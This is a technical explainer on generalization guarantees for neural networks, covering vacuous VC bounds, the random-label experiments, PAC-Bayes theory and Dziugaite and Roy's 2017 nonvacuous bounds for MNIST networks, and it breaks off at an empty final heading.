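# Training neural networks for provable generalization guarantees, and why test accuracy seldom improves

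## What a generalization guarantee says and when it is vacuous

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the network gives the right answers on a set of examples, but its users care about how it does on new ones. A generalization bound is a theorem that puts an upper limit on how often a trained model will err on new data. The limit can be computed from data and holds with a stated probability. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis published the founding result in 1971. Such limits can be informative for small models, but deep networks often have more weights than training examples, and for them most of the known theorems give limits above 100%, which are vacuous because no error rate can exceed 100%.

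Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, computed the first informative bounds for networks of that kind by training the weights to make the bound as low as possible. Others have since extended the approach to larger networks and obtained tighter bounds. However, networks trained this way seldom make fewer errors than ordinarily trained ones, and testing on held-out data also provides a guarantee, with little computation.

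### Risk, training error and test error

A model that classifies handwritten digits learns from a training set of images, each labeled with its digit. The training error is the fraction of these images that the trained model misclassifies. The risk is the probability that the model misclassifies a new example from the same distribution as the training data. Nobody can compute the risk because that distribution is unknown. The usual estimate is the test error, which is the fraction of mistakes on examples not used in training. The training error is a worse estimate because the training procedure fitted the weights to the training examples. The generalization gap is the difference between the risk and the training error.

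Training usually minimizes a smooth surrogate loss instead of the error rate. A tiny change in one weight usually changes no answers, so the error rate is flat except where it jumps, and its slope can't be used to decide how to adjust the weights. A surrogate loss such as cross-entropy falls as the network puts more confidence in the right label. Dziugaite and Roy scale cross-entropy to equal 1 when a two-class network is exactly undecided, so the average loss is never below the error rate. The standard algorithm is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes the slope of the loss on one example or a small batch, moves every weight a small step downhill, and repeats with the next batch.

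### The form of a guarantee

Nearly every guarantee in this field has the same form: with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the data, the risk is at most B. Here δ is a small number fixed in advance, such as 0.05, and B is computed from the data. The value of B for a particular trained model is called its certificate. The probability refers to repeated draws of the data, not to any one trained model. If many laboratories each drew their own data and ran the same procedure with δ = 0.05, at most about one in twenty would get a B below the true risk, and no laboratory could tell from its own data whether this had happened to it.

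A generalization guarantee assumes that the examples are independent draws from one distribution. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, calls this the only unverifiable assumption in his results. He illustrates the difficulty with weather records, where consecutive days are clearly not independent and well-separated days are only roughly so. Future examples must come from the same distribution too. If a hospital trains a model on images from one scanner and then uses it on images from a new one, the guarantee no longer applies. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) lists changes of distribution and inputs altered by an adversary among the matters that the classical bounds do not cover.

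The simplest guarantee is the test-set bound. Fix a model, then draw m fresh examples and count its errors. Each example is like the toss of a biased coin that comes up "error" with probability equal to the risk, so the number of errors follows a binomial distribution. The bound is the largest error rate at which so few errors would still have had probability δ or more. Langford calls it "essentially, perfectly tight". A slightly looser version is easier to write down. If q is the test error and p the unknown risk, then with probability at least 1 − δ

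kl(q ‖ p) ≤ ln(2/δ) / m, where kl(q ‖ p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The function kl measures how implausible an observed rate q would be if the true rate were p. The certificate is the largest p that satisfies the inequality.

Suppose a model makes 180 errors on 10,000 held-out images, a test error of 1.8%. For 95% confidence, ln(2/0.05)/10,000 is 0.000369. The largest p that keeps kl(0.018 ‖ p) below this value is 0.0219, so the test certifies a risk of at most about 2.2%. The exact binomial calculation gives 2.03%. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan, 2021) uses Hoeffding's inequality to derive a cruder formula, which adds √(ln(2/δ)/2m) to the test error and gives 3.2%. This bound is looser because it allows for as much random variation as a 50% error rate would produce, and an error rate near 2% produces much less.

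This calculation does not depend on the size of the network. Besides the assumption about the data, it requires only that the model be chosen independently of the test examples. Langford describes a game in which a learner commits to a classifier before a verifier draws the examples.

### Why counting weights gives an empty limit

The same formula fails on the training set because the network is chosen using those examples. Training searches an enormous collection of candidate networks for one that does well on them, and with enough candidates some will do well by luck. Using this formula therefore requires holding out images that could otherwise be used for training.

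The classical remedy is to prove that the sample misleads about no candidate at all, a property called uniform convergence. For a finite collection the proof is short. For one fixed classifier, the chance that its error on m examples differs from its risk by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2mε²). With N candidates, the chance that this happens to any of them is at most N times as large. Setting that equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound that Zhao states for finite classes: with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate's gap is at most

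√((ln(2N) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

The number of possible networks, N, enters the formula only through its logarithm, but even a modest network can make that logarithm large. One of Dziugaite and Roy's networks has a single hidden layer of 600 units and about 471,000 weights, and they trained it on 55,000 images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. If a computer stores each weight in 32 bits, there are 2 to the power of 15 million possible networks, and the formula limits the gap to 9.7, or 970 percentage points. Allowing each weight only two possible values lowers the limit to about 170 points. Both limits are correct but vacuous, meaning no better than the trivial limit of a 100% error rate.

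Counting stored values is crude because many settings of the weights produce the same answers. A more refined measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which the classifiers can produce every possible pattern of labels. It can differ from the number of parameters. For example, a family of sine curves with one adjustable frequency has infinite VC dimension. When the VC dimension is a finite number k, the gap is at most of order √((k ln(m/k) + ln(1/δ)) / m), so the bound is informative only when the number of examples m is much larger than k.

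VC-dimension bounds are typically vacuous for neural networks. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) covers networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. It proves that a network with W weights in L layers has a VC dimension of at most order W·L·log W, and that some networks of each size come close to that limit. For the 600-unit network, the best known upper limit was 26 million, against 55,000 images. The true value could be far smaller than the upper limit, but Dziugaite and Roy point out that a network's VC dimension is typically at least its number of weights. They calculate that 72 hidden units in the first layer are enough to make such bounds vacuous on MNIST. Each unit has a weight for each of the 784 pixels, so 72 units have 56,448 weights, which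 is more than the number of images.

A vacuous bound does not mean that a network will generalize poorly. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, stress that the classical theorems remain correct but do not apply to high-capacity networks. They explain that a guarantee for every distribution requires low capacity, but a high-capacity network may still do well on the distributions people meet in practice.

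### What the random-label experiments ruled out

A natural defence of the classical account was that SGD reaches only a small part of what an architecture can express. If the reachable networks form a simple class, the old explanation still works if it counts only those networks. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) tested this by replacing the labels of standard image sets with random ones, so that a photograph of a frog might be labelled "truck". Random labels have no pattern to learn, so a procedure confined to simple networks should fail to fit them.

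On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, an Inception network with about 1.65 million weights fitted random labels with no change to its settings. It reached 100% training accuracy and 9.78% test accuracy, which is about chance. The same network, trained on the true labels without the usual regularizers, also reached 100% training accuracy, but its test accuracy was 85.75%. On ImageNet, which has about a million images in 1,000 classes, training accuracy on random labels was 95.20%. Networks could also fit images of pure random noise.

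In the two CIFAR-10 runs, the gap between training and test error was about 14 percentage points with true labels and about 90 with random labels. The architecture, algorithm and images were identical, so any bound on the gap computed from those alone must be the same in both cases. To be valid for the random labels, the bound has to be around 90 points or more, so it cannot guarantee that the network trained on true labels does better than guessing.

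Zhang and colleagues applied this result to three standard measures. The VC dimension depends only on the class of networks. Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best member of a class can match coin-flip labels on the given inputs, is close to its maximum, because the experiment measures it almost directly. Uniform stability, the most that swapping one training example can change the loss on any example, is a worst-case property of the algorithm and does not depend on the labels.

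The defence could still be narrowed to the networks that training produces on real, learnable data. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, constructed cases in which even this fails. They considered only classifiers that gradient descent outputs and whose test error is below a small ε, and showed that two-sided uniform convergence over this set still gives a bound above 1 − ε. In their linear example, the classifier learns the true signal but also stores the noise in its training examples. Reversing that noise produces a data set just as typical as the original, but the classifier gets every example in it wrong. A bound that must hold on every typical data set has to cover this one, so it is large even though the classifier does well on fresh examples.

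The random-label experiments did not rule out bounds that depend on both the labels and the weights found by training, and researchers proposed several, including some based on the size of the weights. Nagarajan and Kolter challenged these bounds too. When they trained small networks on more and more MNIST data, the test error fell but the bounds rose. They also showed that many PAC-Bayes bounds, which loosen as training moves a model further from a preference fixed beforehand, can be no tighter than a two-sided uniform convergence bound. Still, Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, points out that PAC-Bayes bounds can be informative in practice even for models with billions of weights, as long as the models have a prior preference for certain solutions. Dziugaite and Roy's PAC-Bayes bound is informative for their networks trained on true labels and vacuous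 for the one trained on random labels.

### Certifying, explaining and guiding

People want three things from a bound. The first is a certificate, a number that a user can rely on for a given model. The second is an explanation of why training produces models that work on new data. *Position* (Zhang and Louis, 2025) describes these two as the intertwined aims of the classical theory. The third is a training objective. An algorithm can minimize a bound that depends on the weights, in the hope of finding a better model. Vapnik's structural risk minimization is an earlier rule of this kind. It chooses the classifier with the lowest sum of training error and a penalty for the complexity of its class.

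A bound that succeeds at one of these does not necessarily succeed at the others. The test-set bound is excellent for certification but does not explain why a network generalizes, because its formula is the same for a deep network and for a table of memorized answers. It also cannot guide training, because the guarantee no longer holds if the procedure trains on the held-out examples. Even a tight bound computed from training data may explain little. Zhang and Louis examined some of the tightest, which work by compressing the network, and found that most of the bound's value came from training errors that the compressed network makes and the original does not.

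A vacuous bound could still help explain generalization, but only if the measure it uses rises and falls with the test error. For years, bounds based on the size of the weights were widely thought to explain generalization at least "qualitatively", although the ones that Dziugaite and Roy evaluated on SGD-trained networks were vacuous. Such measures do not always follow the error. When Zhang and Louis switched from SGD with momentum to the Adam optimizer on a ResNet-50 image classifier, keeping the learning rate the same, one popular measure, the path norm, fell from around 100,000 to around 0.1 with small training sets, while the test error barely changed.

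Theory can suggest ways to improve a network without providing an informative bound on its test error. For example, classical theory justifies weight decay, a penalty on large weights, as a way of limiting capacity. In one of the comparisons by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, weight decay raised AlexNet's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 79.66% to 81.22%, although there was no informative bound for the network. Obtaining an informative bound also doesn't necessarily improve the model. Dziugaite and Roy's 600-unit network had a test error of 1.8% after ordinary SGD. After they trained it further to lower its bound, it had a guaranteed bound of 16.1% on test error and an actual test error of about 3.4%.

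## PAC-Bayes bounds for networks with random weights

The 16.1% guarantee comes from a PAC-Bayes bound. PAC, short for "probably approximately correct", is the usual name for guarantees that hold with probability at least 1 − δ, and "Bayes" refers to the use of a prior distribution over classifiers. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) traces the subject to John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson's analysis of a Bayesian estimator and to the first bounds, proved by David McAllester. In *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (1999), McAllester presented his bounds as an alternative to the VC dimension. Their penalty depends on the trained network as well as its architecture.

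### From single networks to distributions

The bound for a finite collection of N classifiers splits the permitted failure probability δ equally among them, which produces the ln N in its penalty. The Occam's razor bound, as Langford calls it, instead gives each classifier c the share δP(c), where P(c) is a probability assigned to c before any examples are seen. The penalty for c then contains ln(1/P(c)) instead of ln N, so a classifier assigned a high probability has a small penalty even if the collection is enormous.

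This does not work directly for neural networks, because their weights vary continuously, so any single setting has probability zero and an infinite penalty. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid the problem by applying to a distribution over networks. The prior, P, is a distribution over weights that does not depend on the data used to evaluate the bound. The posterior, Q, is the distribution over weights that training produces. A stochastic network draws new weights from Q for each prediction, and its training error and risk are averages over those draws. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, point out that one can also predict with the mean of Q or combine the predictions of many draws, but the basic theorem covers only the stochastic network.

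The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the prior to the posterior,

KL(Q ‖ P) = the average, over weights w drawn from Q, of ln(Q(w)/P(w)).

The KL divergence is zero when Q equals P and grows as Q concentrates on weights that are improbable under P. If Q is the prior P restricted to a region that holds a thousandth of P's probability, the KL divergence is ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

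In PAC-Bayes bounds, "prior" and "posterior" have looser meanings than in Bayesian statistics, where the prior expresses a belief and Bayes' rule determines the posterior from the prior and the likelihood of the data. McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, stresses that a PAC-Bayes guarantee holds whether or not the prior is true. A badly chosen prior only makes the bound loose. The posterior can be any distribution, found by any method.

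The posterior that minimizes a PAC-Bayes bound can coincide with the Bayesian posterior. *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* (Germain, Bach and colleagues, 2016) starts from a version of the bound that is lowest when m times the average training loss, plus the KL divergence, is lowest. The minimizing posterior gives each w a density proportional to P(w) multiplied by exp(−m × training loss of w). This is Bayes' rule if the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label, but generally not if the loss is the error rate. Establishing the match takes some care, because the standard theorems require a loss between 0 and 1 and the logarithmic loss has no upper limit.

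### The theorem and its proof

Dziugaite and Roy use a version of the theorem that John Langford and Matthias Seeger derived by tightening McAllester's. Fix a prior P, then draw m independent examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior Q satisfies

kl(q ‖ p) ≤ (KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(m/δ)) / (m − 1),

where q is the average training error of the stochastic network and p is its risk. The small kl is the function from the test-set bound, which has ln(2/δ)/m on the right, so the main addition is the KL divergence, the cost of having chosen the network with the same examples that certify it. If training changes nothing and Q equals P, the cost disappears and only a slightly larger logarithm remains.

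*A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem* (Maurer, 2013) gives a short proof with a slightly better constant. For each setting of the weights w, let D(w) be m × kl(training error of w ‖ risk of w). D(w) is large when the training error of w is far from its risk.

For a single w chosen before the data, the training error is usually close to the risk, and large values of D(w) are exponentially rare. Maurer proves that the average of exp(D(w)) over possible samples is at most 2√m when there are at least eight examples. This bound holds for every fixed w, so it also holds on average over w drawn from the prior, provided that the prior was fixed before the sample.

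The next step, called a change of measure, carries the result from the prior to the posterior. For any Q whatsoever,

average of D(w) under Q ≤ KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(average of exp(D(w)) under P).

This inequality involves no statistics and follows from rewriting the average under P as a weighted average under Q and using the concavity of the logarithm. It means that if the sample is badly misleading about only a tiny fraction of the prior, a posterior concentrated on that fraction must have a large KL divergence from the prior.

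By Markov's inequality, a non-negative random quantity exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average of exp(D(w)) under the prior is at most 2√m/δ, and the average of D(w) under Q is therefore at most KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(2√m/δ). Because kl is convex, m × kl(q ‖ p) is no larger than the average of D(w) under Q. Dividing by m gives Maurer's version of the theorem, which has ln(2√m/δ) in place of ln(m/δ) and m in place of m − 1.

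Maurer identifies Markov's inequality as the loosest step and leaves open whether the remaining √m can be removed. The answer hardly matters for neural networks, because the logarithm is already small compared with the KL divergence, which is in the thousands. With 55,000 examples and δ = 0.025, his improvement reduces the logarithm from 14.6 to 9.8.

### Turning the penalty into an error rate

The theorem limits the kl between two error rates, so a further calculation is needed to get a limit on the risk itself. Dziugaite and Roy's 600-unit network, after they had trained it to lower its bound, had a stochastic training error of 2.8% and a KL divergence of 5,144 nats. The right-hand side is then

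(5,144 + 14.6) / 54,999 ≈ 0.094.

The certificate is the largest p for which kl(0.028 ‖ p) is at most 0.094. No simple formula gives this p, but kl increases as p rises above 0.028, so Newton's method can find it in a few steps. It is about 0.161, which matches the 16.1% that Dziugaite and Roy report.

Training by gradient descent is easier with an explicit formula. Pinsker's inequality states that kl(q ‖ p) is at least 2(q − p)², which leads to the square-root form

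p ≤ q + √(penalty/2),

where the penalty is the whole right-hand side of the theorem. For the same network this gives 0.028 + √0.047, or about 24.5%. The square root is especially wasteful when the training error is small. With no training errors at all, a penalty of 0.094 gives 9.0% by exact inversion and 21.7% by the formula. Dziugaite and Roy therefore minimize the square-root form during training and calculate the final certificate by inversion. They note one advantage of the looser form: when the penalty is very large, the exact bound is almost flat near 100% and gives the optimizer no direction, whereas the square-root form still slopes downward.

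The choice of formula also affects which network results from training, since gradient descent responds to the relative slopes of the training-error and penalty terms. García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, show how to calculate the slope of the exact bound without a formula for the inverse. For the 600-unit network, the exact bound rises by about 1.9 percentage points for each extra point of training error and by about 1.0 for each 0.01 added to the penalty. The square-root form rises by 1.0 and 1.15 points respectively. Relative to training error, it puts more than twice as much weight on staying near the prior as the exact bound does. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues also criticize the square-root form in general terms, as loose at small losses, where people want networks to operate. García-Pérez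 and colleagues also prove a tighter explicit formula, q + penalty + √(2 × q × penalty), which gives 19.4% in this example.

### What keeps the KL divergence small

In practice nobody can compute the best posterior for a large network, so researchers usually restrict both distributions to Gaussians, with independent noise on each weight. Suppose that the prior for one weight has mean w₀ and variance λ, and its posterior has mean w and variance s. That weight contributes

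½ [ (w − w₀)²/λ + s/λ − 1 − ln(s/λ) ]

to the KL divergence, and the total is the sum over all weights.

The squared term measures how far training has moved the weight. A move of one prior standard deviation adds half a nat to the KL divergence. The other terms depend on the noise and sum to zero when the posterior is as noisy as the prior. If the weight has to be more precise, their sum rises to 0.32 nats when the noise has half the prior's standard deviation, 1.8 nats at a tenth and 4.1 nats at a hundredth. A weight that doesn't affect the network's answers can keep its prior mean and noise, and it then adds nothing.

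A network with far more weights than examples can have an informative bound if the KL divergence per weight is small enough. The 600-unit network has 471,000 weights and a KL divergence of 5,144 nats, an average of 0.011 nats per weight. With a training error of 2.8%, the KL divergence must stay below about 31,000 nats for the bound to guarantee better performance than random guessing on this two-class problem. If the noise on every weight had to be ten times smaller than the prior's, the KL divergence would have been about 850,000 nats and the bound would have been vacuous.

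Langford works through a simpler example in which the KL divergence does not depend on the number of weights. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and answers according to the sign of the sum. The prior has mean zero and standard deviation one for every weight. The posterior keeps that noise but shifts the mean by a distance μ in the direction found by training, which gives a KL divergence of μ²/2. A larger μ reduces the effect of the noise but increases the penalty. The μ required depends on the margin, which here is the cosine of the angle between an example and the weight vector, counted as positive if the answer is right. At a margin of 0.3 and μ = 10, the noise flips a correct answer with a probability of about 0.1%, and the penalty is 50 nats.

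### Flat minima and short descriptions

A network that tolerates large noise in its weights sits in a flat minimum, a broad region of weight settings that all have low training loss. In a sharp minimum, a small change to the weights raises the loss steeply. Dziugaite and Roy worked from the hypothesis that SGD finds good solutions only when they sit within a relatively large volume of solutions that are nearly as good. If so, a posterior can spread over that volume, which lowers the KL divergence without adding many training errors.

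Flatness by itself is an unreliable measure, however. In a ReLU network, multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but it changes how much noise each of those weights can tolerate. A PAC-Bayes bound measures noise against a fixed prior and also counts the distance from the prior's mean, so it gives a definite answer, but two networks that behave identically may still receive different certificates. Dziugaite and Roy suggest that their own bounds may be substantially too high for a related reason, since large networks have many such symmetries. Independent noise also loosens the bound, because if two weights can vary widely only when they vary together, the noise on each has to be small.

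The same quantity arises from the minimum description length principle, which favours the model that allows the shortest total description of the data. Hinton and van Camp (1993), in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, imagine a sender who has the training inputs and their correct outputs, and a receiver who has only the inputs. The sender transmits a trained network, then the corrections to its outputs. A complicated network needs few corrections but takes many bits to transmit.

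Sending a weight to high precision is expensive, and Hinton and van Camp's "bits back" argument shows how noise reduces the cost:

1. The sender uses a string of random bits to pick a precise weight from the posterior Q, and encodes it with a code based on the prior P, which both sides know. The cost is ln(1/P(w)) nats, plus a constant for the precision.
2. The receiver decodes the weights and the corrections, and now has the complete training set. Running the same learning algorithm on it reproduces Q.
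3. Knowing both Q and the weight that was picked, the receiver can work out the random bits. These have been transmitted for free, so they count as a refund of ln(1/Q(w)) nats plus the same constant.

The average net code length is the average of ln(Q(w)/P(w)) over weights w drawn from Q, which is KL(Q ‖ P). *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding* (Honkela and Valpola, 2004) credits the coding idea to Wallace's 1990 work and uses it to connect description length with approximate Bayesian learning.

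Hinton and van Camp expected a network to generalize well if its weights contained much less information than the outputs in the training set. The 600-unit network meets that condition, since its weights contain 5,144 nats (about 7,400 bits) and the 55,000 two-class labels contain up to 55,000 bits. Storing the weights in the ordinary way takes 15 million bits.

Hinton and van Camp tested the idea as a training method but did not calculate a guarantee. They predicted the effectiveness of peptide molecules from 128 measurements, using a network with 521 weights and only 105 training cases. On 420 test cases, the squared error was 0.286 times that of always guessing the average, compared with 0.317 for carefully tuned weight decay and 0.967 with no penalty on the weights. This was one small task, and the success depended on how they ran the optimization. With the full penalty from the start,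 the weights collapsed to a solution that ignored the inputs, so they began at 5% of the penalty and raised it gradually. The collapsed solution had the shortest description of all, despite a relative error of about 1.0. They called this "a serious embarrassment" for the principle or for their way of describing the weights. A network can therefore have the lowest value of such an objective and still predict poorly.

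### Why the posterior may depend on the data and the prior may not

The theorem holds for every posterior simultaneously, so a training algorithm can search through as many as it likes and keep the one with the lowest bound, without correcting for the search. Only one step in the proof can fail on an unlucky sample, the use of Markov's inequality to bound an average under the prior. That average does not depend on the posterior Q, so if the step holds for the sample, the final bound is correct for all posteriors, including one chosen because its bound is low. The certificate is still valid if the optimizer stops at a mediocre posterior.

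Unlike the posterior, the prior P must not depend on the training sample. The proof first averages over samples for a fixed w, then over draws of w from P, which is valid only if P is the same for every sample. If someone trained a stochastic network and then used its posterior as the prior, the KL divergence would be zero. A network that had memorized 55,000 random labels with no training errors would then be certified to have a risk of at most 0.03%, although its risk on a two-class problem would be 50%.

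A prior can still depend on anything other than the sample, including the architecture, an unrelated data set or the random numbers that set the initial weights. One can also use the sample to choose among priors fixed in advance, but this loosens the bound. If someone writes down 100 priors, gives each a failure probability of δ/100 and picks the best after training, the choice adds ln 100, or 4.6 nats, to the bound's complexity term. Dziugaite and Roy use an infinite list of this kind to choose the prior's variance λ, with shares of δ that shrink along the list. At the variance where their optimization starts, the choice adds about 12 nats, which is negligible beside 5,144.

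Hinton and van Camp, by contrast, fitted the prior to the weights during training and did not count the bits needed to describe it. This is acceptable in a training heuristic, but a certificate calculated the same way would be invalid. Moving the prior's mean toward weights that suit the data can reduce the KL divergence far more than adjusting the prior's variance can, but it requires stronger corrections, which rely on noise in the training procedure or on setting aside part of the data.

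## Training directly on the bound: the 2017 experiment of Dziugaite and Roy

The PAC-Bayes theorem holds for every posterior, so the practical problem is to find one with few training errors and a small KL divergence. To find such a posterior, Dziugaite and Roy trained a network with SGD, then trained it again by gradient descent with the bound as the objective. Building a posterior around a trained network dates from 2001, but the original method worked one weight at a time and suited only very small networks.

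### Sensitivity analysis on small networks

Langford and Caruana, in *(Not) Bounding the True Error*, measured how much noise each weight of a trained network can tolerate. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a network in the usual way.
2. Take each weight in turn, hold the others fixed, and find the amount of Gaussian noise that raises the training error by a chosen amount, such as one percentage point.
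3. Add noise to all the weights at once. This usually does too much damage, so shrink all the noise by one common factor until the total rise in training error equals the chosen amount.
4. Estimate the training error of the resulting stochastic network by drawing many sets of weights, and put it into the PAC-Bayes bound together with the KL divergence.

The prior was a Gaussian centred on zero, with the same variance for every weight.

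Dziugaite and Roy tried the method on networks with two hidden units and deliberately small training sets. One problem was artificial, with 100 training examples and 25 inputs, only one of which carried information about the label. The other used 200 examples from ADULT, a standard set of census records. The bounds were informative, and 100 to 1,000 times lower than the best existing bound for an ordinary network. On ADULT, they allowed the noise to raise the training error by one point, but the error on new data rose by only about half a point.

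Langford and Caruana also checked whether the bound could be used to decide when to stop training, and called it a weak predictor. On both problems the bound was lowest after about 12,000 presentations of training examples. The true error was lowest at about 6,000 on the artificial problem and about 18,000 on ADULT, so stopping where the bound was lowest would have been too late on the artificial problem and too early on ADULT.

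Dziugaite and Roy explain that the method fails for large networks because, when a network has far more weights than it needs, a single weight often has a negligible effect on the training error. The second step then cannot show which weights need more precision than others. Since the weights jointly determine every answer, the noise levels have to be found together. Dziugaite and Roy's procedure also shifts the weights while searching for the noise, which Langford and Caruana had suggested might tighten the bound.

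### The algorithm

The objective is the square-root form of the bound, with a surrogate loss in place of the error rate:

average surrogate loss of the stochastic network + √(penalty/2).

The first term favours a posterior concentrated on weights that fit the data. The second favours one that is noisy and close to the prior. The procedure is as follows:

1. Draw random initial weights w₀ and keep a copy. Train the network with SGD for 20 epochs (passes through the training set), by which time it makes almost no training errors.
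2. Centre the posterior on the SGD solution, with independent Gaussian noise on each weight. The variance of the noise starts out equal to the absolute value of the weight.
3. Centre the prior on w₀, with one variance λ for all weights. Its starting value is e⁻⁶, a standard deviation of about 0.05.
4. Draw one set of weights from the posterior and calculate the slope of the objective there. Use it to adjust the posterior's means, the posterior's variances and λ together. Repeat 200,000 times, with fresh noise each time.
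5. Round λ to a value on a list fixed in advance, and add the cost of having chosen from the list.
6. Draw 150,000 networks from the final posterior, average their training errors, and calculate the certificate from the exact form of the bound.

The fourth step works because each drawn weight equals its mean plus its standard deviation times a standard normal random number. A small change to the mean or standard deviation changes the drawn weight by a known amount, so backpropagation can compute the gradient with respect to both. A single draw gives a noisy estimate of the gradient that is correct on average.

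The list in the fifth step contains the values 0.1 × exp(−j/100) for j = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the j-th value receives a share 6/(π²j²) of δ. Neighbouring values differ by about 1%, so the optimizer can treat λ as continuous, and rounding it afterwards changes the bound very little.

The sixth step is necessary because nobody can calculate the exact training error of a stochastic network, which is an average over infinitely many settings of the weights. With 150,000 draws, a calculation like the one for the test-set bound shows that the true average is at most 0.1 or 0.2 points above the estimate, except with probability 0.01. The PAC-Bayes bound fails with probability at most 0.025, so the certificate holds with probability at least 0.965.

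Dziugaite and Roy got much better bounds by centring the prior on w₀ instead of zero, which they attribute to the network's symmetries. Reordering the 600 units of a hidden layer, along with their weights, leaves the network's outputs unchanged, so each network has 600! equivalent copies. If the prior gives all copies equal probability, a posterior centred on one copy has a larger KL divergence than one spread over all of them, and they prove that the difference is at most the logarithm of the number of copies. For 600 units this limit is about 3,240 nats, which is large compared with the final KL divergence of 5,144, but they saw no practical way to calculate the actual difference. Instead, they relied on the random initialization to break the symmetry. If SGD does not undo the initial ordering of the units, a prior centred on w₀ already gives more probability to the copy SGD finds than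 to the others.

The second stage of training takes far more computation than the first. Dziugaite and Roy did not use small batches for it, so each of its 200,000 steps is a full pass through the 55,000 images, whereas the first stage makes 20 passes. They also tried an objective without the square root, which is closer to the exact bound when there are few training errors, but the results were no different.

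### Results on two-class MNIST

Dziugaite and Roy turned MNIST into a two-class problem by giving one label to the digits 0 to 4 and the other to 5 to 9. They trained fully connected ReLU networks of six sizes on the true labels and one network on random labels.

| Hidden layers | Weights | Test error after SGD | Test error, stochastic network | KL divergence (nats) | Certificate | Upper limit on VC dimension |
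|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 600 units | 471,000 | 1.8% | 3.4% | 5,144 | 16.1% | 26 million |
| 1 of 1,200 | 943,000 | 1.8% | 3.5% | 5,977 | 17.9% | 56 million |
| 2 of 300 | 326,000 | 1.5% | 3.4% | 5,791 | 17.0% | 26 million |
| 2 of 600 | 832,000 | 1.6% | 3.3% | 6,534 | 18.6% | 66 million |
| 2 of 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 8,558 | 22.3% | 187 million |
| 3 of 600 | 1,193,000 | 1.3% | 3.2% | 7,861 | 20.1% | 121 million |
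| 1 of 600, random labels | 472,000 | 50.8% | 50.3% | 201,131 | vacuous | 26 million |

All six certificates for true labels are well below the 50% error rate of random guessing. They also grow slowly with network size. The largest network has seven times as many weights as the smallest, but its KL divergence is only 1.5 times as large.

However, ranking the networks by certificate gives a different order from ranking them by test error. The network with three hidden layers has the lowest test error, both before and after the second stage, but the second-highest certificate. The 600-unit network has the lowest certificate but ties for the highest test error after SGD. The differences in test error are small, but a measure that explained why some networks generalize better than others should at least roughly match their order.

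On random labels, SGD needed 120 epochs to bring the training error down to 0.7%. After the second stage, the stochastic network had a training error of 11.2%, and the square-root penalty alone was 135%. No correct bound could have been below 50%, since no classifier can predict random labels better than chance. But the optimizer also failed to find a much lower bound that was available. A posterior equal to the prior would have a KL divergence of zero and a training error of about 50%, which gives a bound of about 52%. Dziugaite and Roy remark that, ideally, their procedure would have moved the network toward the prior.

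*Dissecting Hessian* (2020) describes a rerun of the experiment with a few settings changed. The bound was 60.5% for random labels and 15.4% for the 600-unit network on true labels. The procedure therefore does distinguish real learning from memorization, but the figure of 135% exaggerates the difference. A fair comparison is between about 16% and something above 50%.

### A certificate for a less accurate network

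For comparison, Dziugaite and Roy tested a path-norm bound on a 600-unit network. They started from unusually small weights to give the bound a better chance, but it became vacuous within a fraction of the first epoch. Penalizing the path norm heavily enough to keep the bound below 100% raised the training error to 20% or 30%, and the bound still guaranteed nothing better than random guessing.

Roy and Džiugaitė (2017) summed up the result in *Deep Neural Networks*, the slides for a talk that December: "Bounds are loose, but only nonvacuous bounds in this setting." The slides also explain the purpose of the work. Many researchers had proposed that SGD has some special property, such as a preference for flat minima, but such a property explains generalization only if someone can show that it implies low risk under realistic conditions. Dziugaite and Roy wanted to show this for the size, flatness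 and location of the minima that SGD finds on MNIST.

Dziugaite and Roy did not aim to improve accuracy, and their stochastic networks make 1.9 to 2.5 times as many test errors as the SGD networks they started from. The added noise causes the extra errors. As the optimizer widened the posterior to reduce the KL divergence, the training error of the 600-unit network rose from 0.1% to 2.8%. The wider posterior still improved the objective, because the KL penalty was much larger than the training error.

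The certificate also applies to a somewhat different network from the one that SGD produced, because the second stage moves the means of the weights as well as adding noise. Dziugaite and Roy say that they could not have obtained such tight bounds without moving the means. To see how far the means had moved, they drew 10,000 networks from each final posterior and measured distances from its centre, scaling each weight by the standard deviation of its noise. On true labels, none of the draws was closer to the centre than the SGD solution. This test is lenient because, with hundreds of thousands of weights, nearly every draw lies about one standard deviation per weight from the centre, so the SGD solution passes if its average shift is noticeably smaller than that. On random labels, the means moved much further.

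### Where the slack comes from

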